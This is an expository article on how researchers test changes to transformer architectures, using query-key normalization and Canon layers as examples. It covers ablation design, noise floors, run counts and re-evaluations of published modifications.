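# How well researchers understand the effects of changes to neural network architectures

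## What an architectural modification is and what it means to understand one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets through many small corrections. Its architecture is fixed and determines which operations the function performs, in what order, and on what inputs. A modification is a deliberate change to the architecture or the training algorithm, and the baseline is the unmodified model used for comparison. Researchers constantly propose modifications but often cannot predict their effects, so they train the modified model and the baseline and compare the results.

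Most current modifications apply to the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Large language models still use it in altered form.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token and added a position signal so that the model could use word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on every token separately.

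In the attention part, the model multiplies each token's vector by three parameter matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score (a "logit") for how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The output for a token is the weighted sum of the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the formula is:

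Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention divides the dot products by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the original setting, undivided scores of 8 are common, and a token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times as much weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such uneven softmax weights make gradients too small to learn from. A transformer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and joins their outputs. The original used eight. A language model also blocks each token from attending to later ones, because otherwise it could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

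The block then adds the attention output to its input vectors. Because of this residual connection, each layer adjusts the vectors instead of replacing them. Normalization rescales the vectors to a standard size. The original transformer normalized after the addition, while Meta's Llama 3 normalizes the input to each part of the block. A common version today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain.

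The feed-forward part comes next, with its own residual connection and normalization:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward layer expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative numbers to zero, and reduced the vector back to 512. After the last block, another matrix and a softmax produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

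### Loss, optimizer and compute

Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.89 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 18, on a geometric average.

The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The optimizer turns gradients into updates, and the learning rate sets how large those updates are. Training breaks down if the rate is too high and takes longer than necessary if it is too low. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. They raised the learning rate over the first 4,000 steps and then gradually lowered it.

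These choices, together with the data, the batch size and the initialization, make up the recipe. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent used a typical research recipe to re-test modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens of English text, using AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a peak learning rate of 0.0003.

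Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which ignores the extra operations that attention needs over long texts. For one of those 1.2-billion-parameter runs, it gives about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 10²⁵ operations, nearly 60,000 times as many. Hardly anyone can afford to train such a model twice to test one modification, so most of the evidence comes from much smaller models. Even mid-sized tests take a lot of compute. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) used about 170,000 GPU hours on 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

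### Where modifications enter

DeepSeek-V4 departs from the original transformer in several ways. One of its two new types of attention layer merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries and lets each query attend only to the entries that score highest for it. Its feed-forward layers use a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks but sends each token through only a few. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

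The model also has a wider residual path, with several parallel residual vectors that are mixed between layers by a learned matrix. DeepSeek-AI found that an earlier form of this design often became numerically unstable when many layers were stacked. It therefore required the matrix's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal.

Muon optimizes most of the parameters. It treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update's strength across directions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the company's later version of Muon, which updates each attention head's query weights separately. For normalization, a simple example from the Tencent re-test is Sandwich Norm, which normalizes the input and output of each part of the block.

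When a developer changes this much at once, researchers cannot tell from the finished model which change had which effect. Testing each change separately does not always predict their combined effect either. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small language models, combined four architectural modifications and found a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects.

### Five questions about a change

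"Understanding" a modification can mean having an answer to any of these questions:

1. Direction: does it help or hurt, on some stated measure, compared with the baseline?
2. Size: by how much, and is that more than the noise floor, the spread among runs that differ only in their random seed?
3. Transfer: does the effect persist in another codebase, recipe, task or model size?
4. Mechanism: what in the computation produces the effect?
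5. Side effects: what else does the change alter, beyond what the researcher set out to improve?

Answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer the next. Query-key normalization (QK-norm) is a good test case because it is one of the simplest modifications and many groups have studied it. It applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys before the model takes their dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so in standard attention, doubling a key's length doubles its score with the same query. After normalization, the score depends only on the vectors' directions and a learned gain.

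### Query-key normalization as a test case

Most direct tests find that QK-norm helps, though usually not by much. Zhao and colleagues measured average accuracy on twelve benchmarks at 1.2 billion parameters and got 0.4882 with QK-norm and 0.4829 without. With three seeds each, the difference is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the fact that they tested nineteen modifications, some of which will look good by chance. *OLMoE* (2024) compared training with and without QK-norm, and the run with it had slightly better training loss and no large spike in the gradients.

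Some designs nearly require QK-norm. When Bertsch and colleagues normalized the output of each part of the block and left QK-norm out, training broke down every time. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) reports that a large Japanese model trained smoothly with QK-norm, but its developers could not tell whether QK-norm was the reason, since the set-up might have been stable anyway. Whether QK-norm helps or hurts therefore depends partly on whether training would have been unstable without it.

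The size of the gain is harder to pin down. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained matched models at five sizes, with these results for loss on held-out text and average accuracy on eight tasks:

| Parameters | Loss, standard | Loss, QK-norm | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, QK-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 37.75% | 39.91% |
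| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 45.35% | 45.91% |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50.24% | 49.61% |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 51.35% | 52.03% |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 55.86% | 55.48% |

At the smallest size, the improvement in loss corresponds to about 9% more probability on the right token. It is gone by 760 million parameters, and from there accuracy is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with a gain that grew from 0.005 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.014 at 3 billion, so no single number can responsibly be given for the size of the effect. Some of that growth may be due to chance in the baseline, which they trained only once at the larger size. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training at that size beat the baseline by at least 0.009, as one would expect if that single run had an unlucky seed. Differences in training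 recipe could also explain the disagreement.

QK-norm transfers well to some settings and badly to others. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) called it inappropriate for latent attention, a design that saves memory by storing keys in compressed form. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) then adapted it to that design and, at 400 million parameters, got lower loss than with QK-Clip, an alternative that shrinks the query and key weights whenever an attention score passes a threshold. On tabular data instead of text, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that QK-norm helped stabilize training, but the learned gains kept growing.

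A change of optimizer caused more trouble. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that used the QK-norm from Olmo 3, an open model by the research institute Ai2. This version of QK-norm normalizes the queries of all heads together. Under the Muon optimizer, the attention scores kept growing anyway. Normalizing each head separately, with everything else unchanged, stopped the growth. According to the report, Muon couples the updates of different heads while the joint normalization limits only their combined size, so a few heads can still grow out of control. A developer who knew only that QK-norm limits attention scores would have wrongly expected the joint version to work with Muon.

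With QK-norm, attention scores can no longer grow just because queries and keys get longer. This follows from the formula, and it is the standard explanation for why QK-norm steadies training. But normalization may not be the only way to get this benefit. *Controlling changes to attention logits* reports comparable stability without it, by adjusting the learning rates of the query and key weights so that scores change slowly. Training ran about 10% faster than with QK-norm, although the tests lasted only 5,000 steps on one dataset.

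Tao and colleagues studied what information QK-norm discards. In trained models of 190 million parameters, they shuffled the lengths of the keys between sequences and left their directions unchanged. Loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the one with QK-norm. The standard model evidently stores useful information in key length, which the normalized model cannot do. It is unclear why the two reach equal loss at 760 million parameters; perhaps the normalized model stores the information elsewhere.

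The side effects took longest to discover. Bertsch and colleagues trained their 26 models on the same data and extended them to handle long texts. Replacing Olmo 3's combination of QK-norm and output normalization with Llama-style input normalization raised the score on HELMET, a suite of long-text tasks, by 6 points. Putting the combination into the Llama 3 architecture lowered the score by 3.8 points. Each swap changes two things, but Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the damage to QK-norm. The usual benchmarks would have given developers little warning, because average scores on sixteen of them before the extension accounted for only 17% of the variation in long-text performance.

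Researchers still disagree about the cause of this damage. Yang and colleagues earlier found that QK-norm spreads attention more evenly over the text, and suggested that this makes long texts harder to handle. Bertsch and colleagues found that QK-norm makes attention less even, and that more even attention was associated with better long-text scores in their models.

A rule that allowed only modifications with understood effects would have to specify which of the five questions a developer must answer. QK-norm, which Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 all use, would probably pass a test on the direction of its effects but fail a strict test on its side effects.

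## How an ablation isolates a change and what can mislead it

Most findings about QK-norm come from ablations, experiments that add, remove or swap one component and hold the rest fixed. If two models differ in only one component, that component should be the cause of any difference in their results that is too large to be chance. In practice it is hard to hold everything else fixed, and even harder to know how large a difference chance can produce.

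### An ablation step by step

Canon layers, a recent modification, make a good example because they are simple and have had unusually expensive tests. A Canon layer supplements attention with a cheap local route between tokens, by mixing the vectors of the three preceding tokens into each token's vector:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

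An ablation starts with a baseline. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) used Llama-style transformers of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and searched for their best learning rates. Allen-Zhu then inserted Canon layers at four places in every transformer layer, which added at most 0.15% to the parameter count. Both versions trained on the same text in the same order, usually a trillion tokens, and were scored on thirteen benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. At 8 billion parameters, the average score was 66.9 without Canon layers and 67.7 with them.

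Ideally the researcher then repeats everything with new seeds, to check that the gain exceeds the noise floor. Allen-Zhu did not, because one run at 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000. Instead, Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, which gave eight matched pairs across sizes and token counts. The version with Canon layers won all eight. If the layers did nothing and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The pairs share data and a seed, so they are not really independent, but a useless modification would still be very unlikely to win all eight.

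An ablation can change more than researchers intend. Allen-Zhu's modified transformers also apply position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so the comparison measures two changes together. Models can also start from different parameter values even when they use the same random seed. In one experiment in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), removing some position-related terms changed the order in which the program drew its random numbers, so 53 of the 140 parameter arrays that the two models shared began with different values. When the researchers copied the starting values from one model to the other, an apparent interaction between architecture and training data moved from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

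An ablation can also mislead if it compares models before a training stage ends, because their rankings can reverse while the learning rate is falling. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for architecture experiments, therefore compares models only at the end of a stage.

### Which budget to match

A fair comparison gives both models the same resources, but which model does better can depend on whether researchers match parameters, compute or time. *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) includes an example with two image classifiers. CaiT-S/36 has 68 million parameters and needs 48 billion operations per image, while DeiT-B has 87 million and needs 55.5 billion. Yet CaiT processes only 24 images per second and DeiT processes 83, probably because CaiT has 36 layers to DeiT's 12 and a GPU has to compute layers one after another. If the two were equally accurate, a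 researcher would pick CaiT based on parameters or operations, but DeiT based on speed.

A mixture of experts leaves most of its parameters idle for any one token, so it looks wasteful next to a standard model with the same number of parameters and efficient next to one that uses the same compute.

Developers pay for wall-clock time, but it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. This is one reason *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) concludes that no single measure of efficiency is enough. Canon layers slowed training by 12 to 14% in their first implementation and by only 2 to 3% once Allen-Zhu had merged them with neighbouring operations. They would probably look useful in a timed comparison with either implementation, because at 8 billion parameters they save about 30% of the tokens needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A modification with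 the same slowdowns that saved 10% of the tokens would look slightly harmful with the slow code and useful with the fast code.

ArchSpace matches compute, and does so at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. With M for the operations per token and D for the number of tokens, each budget is C = M × D, so a costlier architecture gets fewer tokens. Researchers then fit a curve to the five losses:

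L(C) = L∞ + αC^(−γ)

L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α and γ describe how quickly the rest shrinks as compute increases. Comparing two architectures' curves is more informative than comparing their losses at a single compute budget, because the architecture with the lower loss at one budget can have the higher loss at another.

### Under-tuned baselines

A new architecture can also outperform the baseline because its inventors spent more effort tuning its settings. The classic demonstration, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), predates the widespread use of transformers. It re-tested the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory along, against two newer designs with better published results. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by automated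 architecture search (NAS). Melis and colleagues gave all three the same parameter budgets and let an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, the regularization and how to divide parameters between parts of the network. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

The results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

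| Architecture | Earlier published result | After tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the older design, came out ahead. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which is nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. On a third dataset, where the models predicted characters, the LSTM and RHN were almost level. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) lists similar re-evaluations of published claims in image classification, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and several other fields.

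Tuning the baseline still matters for today's models. Allen-Zhu's unmodified 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, which Allen-Zhu attributes to tuning. Adding Canon layers raised the score by another 0.8 to 1.5 points. A researcher who compared the model with Canon layers to Nvidia's baseline could easily have reported a gain several times too large.

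The best learning rate depends on what else is in the model, so giving every model the same rate does not solve the problem. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, at 350 million parameters, the Muon optimizer worked best at a learning rate of about 0.0003, while all the linear-attention variants trained with AdamW did best at 0.001. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for all their modifications, which probably favours the baseline it was meant for. ArchSpace offers a compromise with three levels of effort. Researchers can reuse the baseline's settings, search again over model size and token count, or also retune the learning rate and batch size.

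Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found the same problem in tests of training data. With a 125-million-parameter model, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets. They suggest training small test models at a tiny learning rate, where the curvature of the loss hardly matters. With this method, the ranking of 23 datasets at 125 million parameters had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking for tuned billion-parameter models. The method may work less well for architectures. QK-norm, for example, is useful partly because it keeps training stable, and at a tiny learning rate there is much less instability to prevent.

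### Chance variation and the number of runs

*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) compared two settings of one architecture at 123 million parameters. With random seed 42, the first setting's perplexity was 0.10 lower than the second's. After both settings were run with two more seeds, the first setting's average perplexity was 0.08 higher. Seed 42 happened to produce the first setting's best result of the three and the second setting's worst.

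In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured where such variation comes from. On five tasks, from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to immune proteins, they varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 200 models for each. The choice of examples for the training and test sets contributed the most variance. The random initial weights, which researchers most often vary, generally contributed less than half as much, and randomness in the search for good settings contributed about as much as the initial weights. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing a single run of each method gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. The tasks were small and mostly involved fine-tuning, so these percentages may not hold for pretraining a language model.

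How many runs would be enough? Suppose that each arm of the comparison has n runs and that scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true gain δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

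n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Zhao and colleagues measured a σ of about 0.2 points for their baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, where a run takes roughly 128 accelerator-hours. If σ were the same at 8 billion parameters, testing one modification would cost this much:

| True gain | Runs per arm | Accelerator-hours at 1.2 billion | Cost at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 63 | 16,100 | $12.6 million |
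| 0.2 points | 16 | 4,100 | $3.2 million |
| 0.5 points | 3 | 770 | $600,000 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula treats σ as known, but a researcher with three runs per arm has to estimate it, and an ordinary t-test would then need about four runs per arm. Zhao and colleagues also estimated their σ from three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for such an estimate extends from about half to six times its value. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs for a gain of roughly one σ because they want to miss only 5% of real improvements.

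Researchers rarely repeat pretraining comparisons of large models with independent seeds, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). It cites two recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method. A common compromise is to repeat only the smallest experiment. For *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), researchers trained each of their smallest models with four seeds. The standard deviation in perplexity was at most 0.08 and the gaps between models were 0.40 to 1.05, so four seeds were plenty. These repeats help in judging the larger models' results only if their noise is similar.

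It is not clear that variation between runs shrinks as models grow. Two groups studied pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on an artificial language before it sees real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly large variation among three runs of the same set-up at 154 million parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which used 3 billion parameters, the main effect had the same direction and roughly the same size across three seeds. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model, the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe.

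Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. In each repeat, both arms use the same seed and data order, so some of the random variation affects both scores and cancels out in the difference between them. When paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs required. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing, but they note that it does little to cancel variation from initial weights when the two architectures differ.

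Researchers can also choose less noisy measurements. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (saved copies from the end of training), also divided by the average. They trained twenty extra models of a billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten, and found that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Researchers can therefore use checkpoint noise to identify less reliable benchmarks without extra training. It doesn't replace σ in the formula, though, because a correlation across benchmarks does not make the two quantities equal.

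Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different datasets to measure how often small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models. Rankings were more reliable on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (R = 0.79). On hard tasks, replacing accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer made the rankings much more reliable. For one set of mathematics problems, agreement between models of 150 million and a billion parameters rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. However, this measure is a form of loss, and Zhao and colleagues found modifications that barely changed the loss while accuracy fell sharply. This measure is therefore probably safer for comparing datasets than for comparing architectures.

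### Many attempts, one report

Researchers usually try many variants and publish the best. If one attempt has probability F(v) of scoring at most v, the best of n independent attempts has probability F(v)ⁿ of doing so, so the expected best score rises with n even when all the variants are equally good. With normally distributed scores, the best of twenty equally good variants scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above their common mean. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, that is an apparent gain of almost 0.4 points. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of attempts. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) explains that a smaller model may look better after a few attempts and a bigger one after many, so the result of a comparison can depend on the tuning budget.

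Significance tests have the same weakness. If nineteen modifications do nothing and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 62%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and it cut Zhao and colleagues' six apparent improvements to two. But the stricter threshold also makes real gains harder to detect, raising the number of runs needed per arm from 16 to 30 for a gain of one σ.

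The NAS cell in Melis and colleagues' study may show the effect of this kind of selection. The automated search had tried thousands of candidates and kept the one that did best on the Penn Treebank. On that corpus, with one layer and 24 million parameters, the cell came within 0.2 of the LSTM, but on another corpus, Wikitext-2, it was 3.9 worse. Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had fitted the cell to the first corpus, but they wanted results from deeper versions before concluding this. Readers can correct for selection only if they know how many attempts there were, so contributors to ArchSpace must record their failed trials.

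### Interactions between components

Even a perfect ablation only measures a component's effect in one model. Allen-Zhu also tested linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every token with every earlier one by a running memory of fixed size. In the simplest gated version, each token only adds to the memory, while in Gated DeltaNet it also corrects what the memory already holds. Gated DeltaNet did better at every size, but its lead nearly vanished when Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both designs. Perhaps the correction step had mainly been helping the model mix neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly.

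So the value of the correction step depends on which model the ablation starts from. Researchers can correctly find a clear benefit when they add it to the plain model and almost none when they remove it from the model with Canon layers.

Two changes that each help can also do less together than either does alone. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, QK-norm added 0.5 points and Selective Attention, which lets the model learn to ignore distracting tokens, added 0.4, but the two together added only 0.2. The combination was run once and the standard deviation was about 0.2, so this could be chance.

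Testing whether two changes interact takes many more runs than testing one change. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it requires four arms: the baseline, each change alone, and both together. With n runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/n. This is twice the variance of a simple comparison, so each arm needs twice as many runs for the same precision. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 points when σ is 0.2 takes about 32 runs per arm, or 128 in total, compared with a total of 32 for a single change with an effect of the same size. A design with ten optional changes has 45 pairs to test and 1,024 possible combinations.

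## Re-tests of published transformer modifications

The inventors of a modification usually test it in their own codebase, with a training recipe they know well and on tasks they chose. Two large studies instead compared many published modifications under shared conditions, and both concluded that most do not help. The evidence in the 2021 study supports this conclusion fairly well. The statistical evidence in the 2026 study is weaker than reported, and several of the modifications it tested differed from the published versions.

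### Fifty-one variants at 223 million parameters

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why the most widely used models had adopted so few of the many proposed modifications. They re-implemented 51 variants at Google and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. Like the original transformer, this baseline has one stack of blocks that processes the input and another that generates the output.

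Narang and colleagues first trained every model to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE (language understanding), XSum (summarization) and WebQuestions (factual questions). They also trained each architecture from scratch to translate English into German. Nearly all variants used the baseline's settings and, where possible, matched its parameter count or its number of operations. The team ran the first eighth of training five times for each model to measure chance variation.

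Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only eight of those beat it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight are gated linear units, which multiply the feed-forward layer's activations by a second learned projection of the same input. The other three are a mixture of experts, the similar Switch Transformer and a large lookup memory, and these have two to five times as many parameters as the baseline. A selection of the results:

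| Variant | Parameters | Steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 |
| SwiGLU (a gated linear unit) | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 | 17.6 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 |
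| Transparent attention | 223 million | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 | 14.1 |

Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful variants were of three kinds. Some were small changes, such as a new activation function. Some used more parameters or ran more slowly. The rest had been developed in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase the team used for its tests. The team conjectured that gains depend heavily on implementation details and often don't carry over to other code.

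This is plausible but hard to establish from their data, because two of the Mesh TensorFlow inventions, the mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, also have many more parameters. The codebase may also matter more than their grouping suggests, because Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote both Mesh TensorFlow and the re-test.

Still, at least three of the modifications that did well in a re-test at 223 million parameters are now common in much larger models. Llama-style models use SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a mixture of experts.

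The SuperGLUE scores are less trustworthy than the losses. Of the 51 variants, 28 beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, including all four that only traded depth against width, two of them deeper and two shallower. A variant that used the GeLU activation function instead had the same final loss as the baseline but scored four points higher. The baseline probably scored low by chance in fine-tuning, so many of these wins may not be real. The loss is much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across the baseline's five short runs.

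### Nineteen newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 modifications, most of them newer. Their own count of 20 includes the baseline. They trained every model on the same text with the same recipe and compared average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. They trained the baseline, QK-norm and a modification called Softpick with three seeds each, and every other model once.

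They picked the modifications to cover attention, feed-forward layers, normalization and residual connections, so the set is not a random sample. Each had at least one published evaluation at half a billion parameters or more. These had the largest effects:

| Modification | What it does | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.7 |
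| QK-norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.5 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part of a block | +0.5 |
| ReLU² | Uses a squared activation without a gate | +0.5 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to ignore distracting tokens | +0.4 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.5 |
| LayerScale | Multiplies each layer's output by small learned factors | −0.9 |
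| Hyper-connections | Runs several residual paths in parallel | −2.0 |
| Attention residuals | Replaces the residual sum with a learned mixture of earlier layers | −6.1 |
| SSMax | Makes attention sharper for longer texts | −6.2 |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently, without a softmax | −16.1 |

The other seven changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and differences that small mean little. One of the seven, Softmax-Cap, limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but scores in these models almost never exceed those limits, so it is practically another baseline run. Yet it scored 0.25 points above the baseline's average.

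GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, is in both the 2021 and 2026 sets of modifications, although Zhao and colleagues say the sets have nothing in common. GeGLU and SwiGLU performed almost equally in both studies, with losses differing by only 0.003 in 2021 and accuracies by 0.05 points in 2026. Zhao and colleagues also describe the 2021 study as a single-seed comparison of perplexity, but it included repeated runs and four tasks.

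### How many of the effects are statistically significant

Zhao and colleagues judge each result by dividing the change in accuracy by 0.208 points, the standard deviation of the three baseline runs. This gives Softpick a z-score of 4.47. They then use a normal distribution to convert the z-score to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the modification did nothing. This treats the standard deviation and the baseline's true average as known, but both are estimates from three runs.

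If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between one run and the average of three has variance σ² + σ²/3, or 4σ²/3. The right statistic is therefore

t = z / √(4/3)

with two degrees of freedom, because three runs leave only two independent pieces of information about σ. The two-sided p-value is then

p = 1 − t / √(t² + 2)

The best result, Softpick's, has a t of 3.87 and a p of about 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold even before correcting for the number of tests. A single run would need a gain of about 1 point to pass, or 4.7 points after a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. A real gain of half a point, which a developer might well want, had almost no chance of passing.

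This test is perhaps too harsh, because there is more information about noise than the three baseline runs provide. Pooling the variation among the nine runs of the baseline, QK-norm and Softpick gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points with six degrees of freedom. This assumes that all the models are equally noisy. The table shows the p-values after correction for 19 tests:

| Modification | As published | Three baseline runs | Nine pooled runs |
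|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.00015 | 1 | 0.05 |
| HybridNorm | 0.027 | 1 | 0.24 |
| LayerScale | 0.00018 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Hyper-connections | below 0.001 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Attention residuals | below 0.001 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| SSMax | below 0.001 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Sigmoid attention | below 0.001 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Three degradations survive either way: sigmoid attention, SSMax and attention residuals. The damage from hyper-connections is significant only with the pooled estimate.

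The extra seeds strengthen the evidence for Softpick. With three runs in each group, Zhao and colleagues get p = 0.0053 from Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads. They chose Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest of the modifications that depart from softmax, so the result needs some correction for the number of modifications, although they argue that it doesn't. Multiplying the p-value by 19 gives about 0.10.

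Another option is to leave out the run that got Softpick selected and test only the two later runs, which beat the baseline by 0.9 points (p ≈ 0.02). Softpick probably helps in this set-up, but the evidence is far weaker than the published p-value of 0.00015 suggests.

Zhao and colleagues write in one place that each of the three seeds changed the order of the training text, and in another that the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, their noise floor leaves out one source of variation and is probably too low.

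The 1.2-billion-parameter results show that none of the 19 modifications produced a large gain under this recipe, but they can't distinguish a small gain from none. "Most modifications do not transfer" is therefore too strong a conclusion to draw from them.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Sigmoid attention is the most striking failure. It applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to each attention score separately and divides by the sequence length, so the weights need not add up to one. Its loss rose only slightly, from 2.489 to 2.547 (2.4%, according to Zhao and colleagues), but its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 32.2%, which is close to guessing on these benchmarks.

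A gap like this is possible because the loss is an average over all tokens. Predicting a token rarely depends on finding one particular word much earlier in the text, so a model can fail at this with little effect on its loss. LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage, tests this ability, and sigmoid attention's score fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues think that without softmax the model cannot concentrate its attention on one token.

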